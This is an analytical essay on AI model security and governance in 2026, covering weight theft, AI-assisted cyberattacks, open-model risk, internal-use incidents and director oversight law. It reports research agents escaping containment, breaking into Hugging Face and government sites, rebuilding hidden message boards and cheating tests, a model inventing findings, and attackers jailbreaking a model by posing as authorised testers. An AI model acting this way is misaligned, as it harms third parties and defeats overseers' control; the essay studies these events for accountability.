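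Anthropic's account is fairly reassuring about the weights, because an intruder who had reached the sales and personnel systems hadn't reached the models. But salaries and internal messages can help someone choose an employee to bribe or impersonate, and the Discord group had relied on information from an earlier breach at another company.

Some threats come from a developer's own staff. On 9 October the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer, whom they accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (October 2026) reported that OpenAI had seen no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. If the accusation is true, the device would have recorded executives' plans, not a model, but the company would still have failed to screen out someone willing to spy on it.

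None of these incidents is known to have involved the theft of a developer's model weights, which would be the most serious loss. They were also the easiest incidents to discover, because the Discord group showed off to reporters and Cathedral wrote a report. A foreign intelligence service that had copied a model would try to keep it secret, so the public record gives only a minimum for the number of breaches.

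### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The US National Security Agency lost a dangerous capability to criminals. It had found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and built a tool, EternalBlue, that exploited the flaw to break into computers. The agency reportedly kept the flaw secret for more than five years. It warned Microsoft only after learning that somebody had taken the tool, and Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017.

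In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. In May an attacker used it to spread WannaCry, a program that copied itself from machine to machine and encrypted people's files. The attacker demanded payment to unlock them. Within days WannaCry had hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted about a third of National Health Service trusts, and the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

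The NSA answers to the president, to committees of Congress and, for some of its work, to a court. This oversight did not keep the tool secure, and the agency has never publicly explained how it lost the tool. An accountable holder can therefore accidentally supply the worst unaccountable actors, and the people harmed may have no say over how well it guards its secrets.

Microsoft's fix had been available for two months when WannaCry spread, so most of the victims had a head start that they didn't use.

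EternalBlue exploited one flaw and became less useful as people updated their machines, whereas a stolen model could keep looking for new flaws. But anyone could run EternalBlue on an ordinary computer, while the largest models need expensive servers.

### How far open models trail

Most outsiders don't need to steal a model if they are willing to wait for an open-weight one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 independent experts worked on, repeated the figure. The UK institute estimated in July that the lag for hacking was shorter, at four to seven months.

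If that shorter lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open model would match it between August and November 2026. It may well take longer, because Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws and the lag describes more typical models. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have comparable models in 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027.

In biology, the gap between open and closed models has at times nearly vanished. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it compared the model with o3, its best closed model at the time, on troubleshooting and the tacit knowledge that people usually pick up by working in a laboratory. According to Zhang, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's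 estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss could give the public new biological capabilities, and it released the model.

OpenAI had launched o3 less than four months earlier, so the lag on this test was shorter than any of the general estimates. But a model can answer questions about laboratory work without being able to guide a beginner through months of it. When several models score close to the experts, the test may also have become too easy to show differences between them. The result is good evidence that withholding o3's weights didn't keep this kind of knowledge from the public for long, but weaker evidence about how many people could now make a weapon.

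### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

For most of the year, officials saw much more evidence of AI helping people fix software than attack it. In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). On 3 November, Richard Horne, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), predicted an "unprecedented rise" in incidents. The Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month, but experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

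Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, dating back to September. The attacks had evidently been increasing while officials were still saying they couldn't see an increase. Victims take time to notice intrusions and report them, so a month with few reported attacks is poor evidence that few occurred.

The attackers didn't need the most capable models. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes software frameworks that let AI agents carry out an attack. The frameworks were originally built for testing an organisation's own defences, but attackers combined them with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. One framework was reportedly used in an attack that compromised the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

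The NCSC said the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, and that their tools did not let them do anything a typical attacker couldn't. The agents were faster and cheaper than people, searched more thoroughly and learned from their failures immediately. They were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the agency warned that future frameworks might be stealthier. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

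Figures from Japan suggest a steep rise there too. The privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). That is nearly eight times the spring's daily rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but reports can jump for other reasons, such as a flaw in a widely used product, which could produce hundreds in a fortnight.

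On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, December 2026). Targeting a power company is much easier than shutting it down, so the warning is stronger evidence of attackers' aims than of their success.

These warnings support both sides of the argument about access. Cheap open models are useful to criminals. But attackers did all this without the restricted models, so keeping those models private wouldn't have prevented it. Developers are responsible for dealing with resold access, because it runs through services they host and can monitor.

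### What developers catch on their own services

Developers' reports on customers they have banned give more detail about how people misuse models. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a larger case, an espionage campaign by a group it called GTG-1002 and believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state. Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent* recounts how AI agents looked for weaknesses, exploited them, moved through the victims' networks and analysed what they found. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. The group went after about 30 targets and got into a few. Anthropic's model, Claude, hampered the campaign by exaggerating its findings and sometimes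 inventing them, so the operators had to check its results.

Some of the misuse that developers catch involves no dangerous capability. The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (October 2026) reported that the Iranian operators had placed nearly 100 articles under false names in about a dozen outlets. Their AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention. People could write and place such material before ChatGPT existed, though more slowly.

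Hosting Claude let Anthropic notice the GTG-1002 campaign, ban the accounts and warn the victims, but the attackers had already broken into some networks by then. They had got past Claude's safeguards by posing as security professionals doing authorised tests.

If the same group had run an open model on its own machines, no developer would have seen what it did. Such reports therefore make hosted models look more dangerous, relative to open ones, than they are. They also come from companies that choose what to disclose and have an interest in seeming vigilant.

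### What an unguarded frontier model could do

The record so far mostly covers what attackers did with older or weaker models. In December the UK's AI Security Institute published tests that suggest what attackers might do with the best models if they obtained them without safeguards. The April test had used a small, weakly defended network with a route the institute had planted for the model to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a new network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route. The institute spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

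Two OpenAI models took over the network every time they completed a run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

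The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier simulated networks. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

At the median price, an attacker with $100,000 could make nearly 600 attempts, though not necessarily 600 break-ins, because the test was easier than a real attack in several ways. No security team was watching the network, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error gave the model a head start. If Astra is as noisy as the agents the NCSC has been seeing, an alert security team might have caught it, but the test couldn't show whether one would have.

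The institute had also switched off the safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. In *path to astra*, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If ten jailbreak attempts were independent, there would still be about a 59% chance that at least one would work. But an attack on a whole network needs the model to cooperate repeatedly, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. The safeguards therefore probably stop many people, but it is hard to say how well they would stop a skilled and patient attacker.

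Irregular, another outside evaluator, tested whether models could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any in the top difficulty tier. So even without safeguards, Astra would not have let its user break into everything at the time of Irregular's tests.

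OpenAI put GPT-5.6, which never took over Zero Energy, on restricted release in June. About five months later, in November, it launched GPT-6.2 Astra, which always did. At this pace, even a lag of four to seven months between closed and open models can mean that open models fail at a task closed models do reliably.

### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, sets out a framework for assessing the marginal risk of open models. An analyst specifies a threat, then assesses how serious it already is and how well existing defences deal with it. The analyst then examines the evidence that the model makes the threat worse, considers how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions behind the answer. When Kapoor and colleagues applied this framework to earlier studies of misuse, they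 found that the research wasn't good enough to establish the marginal risk of open models.

For a single threat, the calculation is

marginal risk = expected harm with the model − expected harm without it

where expected harm is the number of attempts, multiplied by the share that succeed and the average damage from a success. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million, for a total of $20 million. A model that doubled the success rate would add $20 million. A model that left the success rate alone but made attacks so cheap that criminals made 5,000 attempts would add $80 million.

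The NCSC found that attackers had gained "no new capability". But the frameworks seem to have raised the number of attempts, and a large enough increase can do more damage than a new skill. The finding still suggests that the marginal risk came from making ordinary attacks easier, which open models and resold access had already done.

A leak of an unguarded GPT-6.2 Astra would add relatively little to the risk faced by organisations with poor security, because they are already exposed to weaker tools. Organisations that currently stay safe by doing the basics well would have the most to lose. Zero Energy, for example, followed many of the practices that the NCSC recommends, and GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't take it over. Restriction may be preventing a good deal of harm to such organisations.

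The answer also depends on the attacker. A leading intelligence service can already break into well-defended networks, so Astra would mainly save it time and money, while a small criminal gang might gain an ability it had never had. Zhang proposes that, before testing a model, developers describe the attacker they have in mind, covering technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time. Otherwise one developer might call a model safe after imagining a lone amateur, while another called it dangerous after imagining a state laboratory.

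Baselines for biological weapons are particularly uncertain because there have been so few attacks to learn from. In February 2026 Anthropic said that, even after extensive tests, it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. The same month, the machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A low estimate of marginal risk may therefore mean only that nobody has found a way to measure that risk.

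Even accurate estimates of marginal risk can mislead if developers make them one release at a time. OpenAI could say that gpt-oss was only slightly better at biology than open models the public already had, and the next developer can compare its model with gpt-oss. If each of ten releases raised attackers' success rate by 5%, every developer could call its own contribution small, but together they would have raised it by 63%. Marginal risk is useful for deciding whether one more release matters, but an analyst would have to compare today's world with one that had no open models to learn whether they have made it more dangerous as a group.

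### What incident counts miss

Governments and companies count the attacks they notice, and some kinds are easier to notice than others. The NCSC could recognise many of the autumn's attacks as AI-driven because the agents were noisy. A quieter agent would look like a skilled human or go unnoticed. Conversely, investigators who expect to find AI may blame it for attacks that a person carried out with ordinary automated tools.

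The fact that an attacker used AI doesn't show how much of the harm the AI caused. Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90% for GTG-1002 is the AI's share of the work. A state-sponsored group might have broken into the same few networks with more staff and more time, in which case the AI caused much less than 80% of the harm. If an amateur couldn't have started without a model, the AI's share of the harm would be close to 100%, even if the amateur did half the work.

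The attacks that restriction prevented are even harder to count. A user whose request is refused may try again with an open model, so refusals can't all be counted as prevented attacks. Some people will have given up, and others will never have tried because they expected a refusal or an investigation, but attacks that never happened don't appear in crime reports.

For the same reason, the good behaviour of the group that got into Mythos is weak evidence of how the next group will behave. Suppose the group had five members. Even if 45% of all the people likely to obtain such a model were willing to use it for an attack, there would still be a 5% chance that none of those five was.

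Better evidence may come when open models catch up with Astra. If they trail by four months to a year, that should happen between March and November 2027. If ordinary criminals begin to breach well-defended organisations only then, restriction will probably have protected those organisations until that point. If criminals still can't breach them, either the tests run without defenders exaggerated the danger or the defenders used the extra time to strengthen their security. Incident counts alone won't be enough to tell which.

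## How developers have used the models they hold

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was running its own models on its own computers, and no outsider had stolen a model or tricked one into misbehaving. The one mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in May and June the company began training several research models by reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. The company intended many of the agents to work without access to the internet or to one another. On 12 May an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file, and on 26 May one reached the internet.

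On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team opened an incident the next day and later rebuilt the service. The rebuild happened to erase the agents' messages, but the leaders handling the incident didn't know that agents had been communicating through the service. OpenAI then restarted its hacking tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

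In ExploitGym, one of these tests, a model must break into pieces of software and retrieve a hidden answer from each. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of the tasks may have no known solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. When agents got stuck, they began looking for answers on other companies' computers. On 9 July, one agent broke into a customer's application running at Modal, a cloud computing company.

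Over the next few days, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took complete control of at least one and copied a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The break-in didn't improve the agents' test scores. Most of the agents already had the right answer by cheating, but they had misunderstood how OpenAI was marking it.

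OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, 68 days after the first note and eight days after agents began running commands at Hugging Face. Hugging Face had announced the breach on 16 July but did not know whose model was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company first detected the breach with AI-assisted tools and reported it to law enforcement. By the time OpenAI noticed, agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI connected the two cases on 20 July and announced its role the next day.

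Some OpenAI staff had seen signs much earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't say in its account that this team warned anyone, so it's unclear whether people failed to report the problem or managers failed to act on a report. The company accepts that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

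The agents were also running without many of the protections that OpenAI gives its customers, because OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards to learn what the models could do. That is a reasonable way to measure a dangerous capability, but it makes containment and monitoring more important. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning. It used them on most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. The monitors it had in July might have done worse, because it has since improved them with the benefit of hindsight.

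In a later test, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT reduced the model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI could therefore have made its internal tests much safer with protections it already had, but it would have learned less about what the model could do without them.

The company changed a good deal afterwards:

- It quarantined the weights of the research model and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.
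- It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. For Astra-class models, the requirement covers all use with tools.
- For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
- It is writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.
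- It is training models to stop or ask for help when a task seems impossible.

The pause is the biggest sacrifice of these, because it delayed frontier research. The new monitoring rule would have covered the tests that led to the break-in, and the 30-minute rule would have made responders less likely to misjudge what they were seeing. But OpenAI wrote all these rules for itself and can change them.

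### The other websites

At first OpenAI said its review had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face incident. It added that agents had used four accounts on four other services during that incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. On 28 July, Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported that Modal had confirmed one of its customers was a victim.

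According to Semafor's *OpenAI implicated in another hack* (2026), Reuters reported in early September that OpenAI's agents had hacked a German website in the spring and that the company had declined to disclose it. The site was DseWiki, a mostly dormant programming wiki, where agents exchanged messages for roughly two months. A moderator found the messages in June and started deleting them, and the agents created backup pages. SiliconANGLE adds that OpenAI employees began visiting the wiki after the activity stopped, which suggests that some of them knew about it before the public did.

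After the Hugging Face incident, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan complained that the company had refused to answer (Fortune, 2026). Independent researchers soon identified at least 12 more websites that the agents had reached (Nolan, 2026). In a letter to Altman on 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) called the activity "more sprawling and significant" than OpenAI had disclosed, and cited reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of its failures.

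Former officials and security experts warned in August that a similar accident could hit the US government, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026). On 17 June, agents had already sent more than 200,000 requests to an Education Department website, including a crude hacking attempt that failed. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) traced the requests in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, published by the research lab Transluce. The source looks like a question from a public test of web research, about which of four states had the most school counsellors for each student reported as a victim of racial harassment.

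Cable and colleagues found aggressive but less serious activity on the websites of the White House, the Departments of War, Justice and Commerce, and agencies in five states. Agents often used the sites in unintended ways and sometimes broke the sites' stated rules. There were also failed attempts to hack a Canadian government archive, though the researchers could not confidently attribute those to OpenAI. They found no case in their data of an agent obtaining information that wasn't already public.

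OpenAI itself disclosed on 25 September that its agents had taken public information from two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, and had accessed Census Bureau data. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* reported that the company had found no use of SEC credentials and no access to the agency's private information. The same day, The New York Times reported that the incidents involving the SEC and the education and commerce departments had happened without OpenAI's knowledge. The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026), which carried that report, quotes Altman admitting that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in disclosing incidents.

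Most of the activity on American government sites was closer to abusive data collection than to a break-in. A case in Australia seems to have been worse, because the Australian government confirmed that OpenAI's agents had reached non-public files on websites of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals how its AI agents went rogue on US government websites* (2026).

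The public often learned of these events months after they happened:

| Activity | When it happened | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Agents exchanging messages on a German wiki | About two months, beginning in the spring | Early September |
| Requests and a failed hack at the Education Department | 17 June | 25 September |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 10–13 July | 16 July, and OpenAI's role on 21 July |

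The quickest disclosure came in the case where the victim had already announced the breach and was looking for the culprit.

### Whether to blame the models or the company

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly, examined the Hugging Face incident in September. It found in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* that no human had directed the individual steps. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says the immediate lesson is that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked". But the panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

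In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object to this emphasis, saying the panel treated corporate misconduct as a technical mystery and neglected established forms of corporate liability. They have a point about responsibility, because whatever goals the agents had picked up in training, people at OpenAI set impossible tasks, reduced the safeguards, left the monitors off and restarted the tests after the July outage.

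However, the models' behaviour affects how much care a developer needs to take. Anthropic has disclosed that three of its own models left an isolated test environment and hacked two websites and a cybersecurity company's internal systems. *OpenAI Bots Go Rogue Again, This Time On US Government Sites* (Greenbaum, 2026) reports that Google and Meta have admitted to similar behaviour by their AI. Perhaps all four companies were careless. But if they took precautions that used to be reasonable, those precautions are no longer good enough, and even a conscientious developer could lose control of a model. That would be worse for people who want to leave dangerous capabilities with developers, because replacing careless managers wouldn't fix it.

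### Shelved models and delays

Developers have also held back models to their own disadvantage. In late September OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

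This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a release because of its own safety tests. The sacrifice was fairly brief, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. The news also came three days after OpenAI's disclosure about government websites, when Congress and the press were watching the company closely. OpenAI may have decided purely on the test results, but the episode doesn't show what it would have done without that scrutiny.

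Anthropic announced a different kind of restraint on 30 November, in Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes it as a sequel to Amodei's September call for a slowdown. The company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym, 2026). A commenter on that piece said Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work.

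The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, modelled the training delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) and estimated that it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the six weeks. Amodei and the forecasters could both be right, because Anthropic can lose six weeks on one model while the field barely slows down, since its smaller-scale research and its competitors' work continue. The delay may still be worthwhile if it makes the next model's weights harder to steal.

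Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work on making AI more capable. He had previously suggested a much longer wait, required by law. Two weeks could be enough if testers know what to look for and search hard, but at OpenAI nearly eight weeks passed between the first observed signs of trouble and the alert that led to an investigation. The wait doesn't cover other internal work, and because no law requires it, Anthropic can shorten it for a model it is eager to use.

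### Models the public can't use

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The pause protects the public from some misuse, but if staff keep using the new models, it widens the gap between what the company and everyone else can do.

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others said training should stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

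Keeping a model internal would be a poor answer to the problem they described. A model that is hard to control can do damage before any customer has used it, as the one behind the Hugging Face break-in did. A developer can still use an unreleased model to write code, run experiments and help build a successor. Withholding a model stops malicious customers from using it, which matters a great deal for biological weapons, but does nothing about accidents in testing, theft of the weights or misuse by executives. Anthropic acknowledged to Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and said the company may slow down or hold back. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

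Withholding a model also leaves fewer people to find its faults, which was Konwinski's objection to closed development. A company that isn't selling a model can devote more computing power to internal use, so it may run more copies internally than it would after a release.

A developer can limit internal use only by restricting its own staff and agents. OpenAI did this when it quarantined the research model's weights, and Anthropic's two-week wait would do it briefly for one kind of work. Neither company has promised to stop using every model it considers too dangerous to sell.

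### Negligence, haste and abuse of power

Critics accuse developers of carelessness, of cutting corners to beat competitors and of wanting power, and each accusation requires different evidence. To show carelessness, critics need only show that a company failed to take precautions it should have taken. To show that it cut corners, they need evidence that it accepted a risk to save time or money. To show abuse, they need evidence that somebody deliberately used a model to gain power at other people's expense.

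Negligence, in the everyday sense, is well documented. OpenAI acknowledges that it had monitors that could have caught the agents but did not use them during the tests. It also acknowledges that staff noticed warning signs in May, and that the people who handled the July outage did not know what those staff had seen. The UN panel reached a similar conclusion about basic security. Only the courts can decide whether any of this meets a legal standard of negligence.

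The evidence of haste is more circumstantial. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests within days of an outage it did not fully understand. On 28 July, a week after admitting its role at Hugging Face, it was pressing the government for approval to release its most powerful model. On 26 August it described GPT-6 Astra as upcoming. By 9 September Blumenthal was calling Astra OpenAI's newest model and complaining that it was harder to audit and more prone to deception than earlier ones. In June, Anthropic reversed its position on a general release within a week.

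Haste could explain all of this, but so could poor communication or honest confidence in a fix. OpenAI paused some of its most valuable training after the incident, which a company concerned only with speed would not have done. Internal messages or schedules showing that a manager knowingly accepted a danger to meet a deadline would be much stronger evidence, but outsiders rarely see those unless someone leaks them or a court orders their disclosure.

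OpenAI's slow disclosure doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. Part of the delay came from poor monitoring, since OpenAI couldn't disclose activity it hadn't noticed. But if Reuters is right that it declined to disclose the German incident, that was deliberate, perhaps to avoid embarrassment or to finish investigating first. Either way, people who could have questioned its conduct in the summer had to wait until September.

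None of these incidents shows a developer deliberately abusing a model to gain power. The agents were looking for test answers and school statistics, and nobody had told them to break into anything outside the tests. However, the investigators were studying misbehaviour by models, so they were unlikely to find a chief executive using an obedient model to weaken a competitor or influence an election.

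The lack of known abuses is reassuring only to the extent that outsiders would have heard about any that occurred. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that an executive has abused an internal model. Hearing of no such abuse should lower that estimate to about 0.5% if abuse would become public 90% of the time, but only to about 4.5% if it would become public 10% of the time.

The true figure for AI companies is unknown, but there are reasons to think it is low. Outsiders found OpenAI's agents because they left traces on other people's computers, including a wiki and a public web archive. Even so, the public didn't learn of the 200,000 requests to the Education Department for 100 days. An executive who asked a model to plan a political campaign, or to give its successor a secret loyalty, might leave no traces outside the company. OpenAI's new monitors might detect this, at least when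 the model was using tools, but their alerts go to the executives' own employees.

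## Shareholders, directors and company charters

Executives may control the staff who receive safety alerts, but they answer to a board of directors, which can order an investigation and question or replace the chief executive. Directors owe a duty of care and a duty of loyalty to the company and its shareholders, but not to the people a product might hurt. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before deciding, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own.

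Most large American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts have settled much of what these duties mean. Those courts rarely second-guess a business decision that turned out badly if the directors informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and honestly thought they were helping the company.

### The duty of oversight

Shareholders sometimes accuse directors of not paying attention, rather than of making a bad decision. Caremark, a healthcare company, paid about $250 million after its staff illegally paid doctors to refer patients, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. In 1996 the Delaware Court of Chancery approved a modest settlement and said that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious legal risks to them.

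The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this duty in Stone v. Ritter (2006), a case about a bank that had paid $50 million in penalties for failing to report suspicious transactions. Directors breach the duty if they make no effort to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore its reports. The shareholders lost because the bank's directors had a reporting system.

Stone v. Ritter made oversight part of the duty of loyalty, so an oversight claim requires bad faith. Delaware lets companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most do, but it doesn't let them excuse disloyalty. Gross negligence isn't enough to establish bad faith. Directors must know that they are failing in their duties, as Wachtell Lipton, a law firm that often defends boards, explains in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026).

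In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder suit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, after three people died in a listeria outbreak linked to the company. The board had no food-safety committee and did not regularly discuss food safety, which the court considered central to the company's survival. Containing dangerous models is presumably as central to a frontier developer, so a board that never asked about it would have a weak defence against a similar suit.

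The same argument worked against Boeing after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. Its board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and received no regular safety reports. The suit survived a motion to dismiss, and the parties settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), Boeing also created a safety committee of independent directors and put safety on the agenda of every board meeting.

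In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off another Boeing aircraft at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed the four bolts that held it and had not put them back. Eight people suffered minor injuries, and regulators later identified 97 alleged breaches of their rules. Shareholders sued again, listing 95 pages of warnings that they said the directors had ignored, such as reports that the workforce was inexperienced and that unfinished aircraft were moving down the assembly line.

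The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in August 2026. Yim, Cohen and Weiden explain in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* that regular reports of unsolved problems could mean the reporting system was working. To count as a "red flag", a warning must reach the directors, concern misconduct similar to what caused the eventual harm, and be so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. How the board responded to lesser warnings was a business decision, even though years of effort had brought little improvement.

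After this ruling, directors have a strong reason to set up a safety committee and read its reports, but a much weaker reason to make sure the problems are fixed. AI companies have promised the White House that they will have similar board committees. These might well improve safety, and they would also make oversight suits harder to win.

Yim and colleagues contrast the Boeing ruling with a 2025 case against the directors of Regions Bank. That board knew about an illegal practice and let it continue for a year and a half while the bank looked for ways to replace the revenue. The court allowed the claim and treated a former executive's complaint as a red flag. A developer's board would be exposed to a similar claim if it learned that the company was breaking a safety law and delayed fixing the problem to avoid falling behind a rival.

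The Hugging Face incident would be a harder case for shareholders. Staff at OpenAI saw agents misbehaving in May, but nothing published so far shows that the warning reached the directors. If it didn't, the directors had no red flag to ignore, and shareholders would have to argue that the board had never tried to set up a system for hearing about such problems. The board could probably defend itself by showing that a system existed, even if it worked badly.

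### Harm to the company and harm to everyone else

An oversight claim belongs to the company, so shareholders sue on its behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. Before suing, they must ask the board to bring the case or show that most of the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, but the shareholders' oversight suit was about Boeing's losses. Injured people have to bring their own cases under other laws.

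Suppose a release would earn a developer $5 billion but has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs the company $100 billion and outsiders $1 trillion. On average, the company gains $4 billion and outsiders lose $10 billion. A board that considered only the company's interests could approve the release after a careful discussion, and its shareholders would have no grounds to object.

Delaware law treats deliberate lawbreaking as bad faith, even when it is profitable. The duty of oversight therefore depends on other laws. The Boeing court regarded many of the alleged red flags as ordinary business risks rather than legal violations, although aviation is one of the most heavily regulated industries. Few laws govern how a developer uses a model internally, so a judge would find it even easier to classify a worrying report about such use as a business risk.

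### Who can enforce a public purpose

The directors of a public benefit corporation must consider the people its conduct affects as well as its shareholders, but only shareholders can sue to make them balance those interests properly. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Under Delaware's statute, its directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of that purpose.

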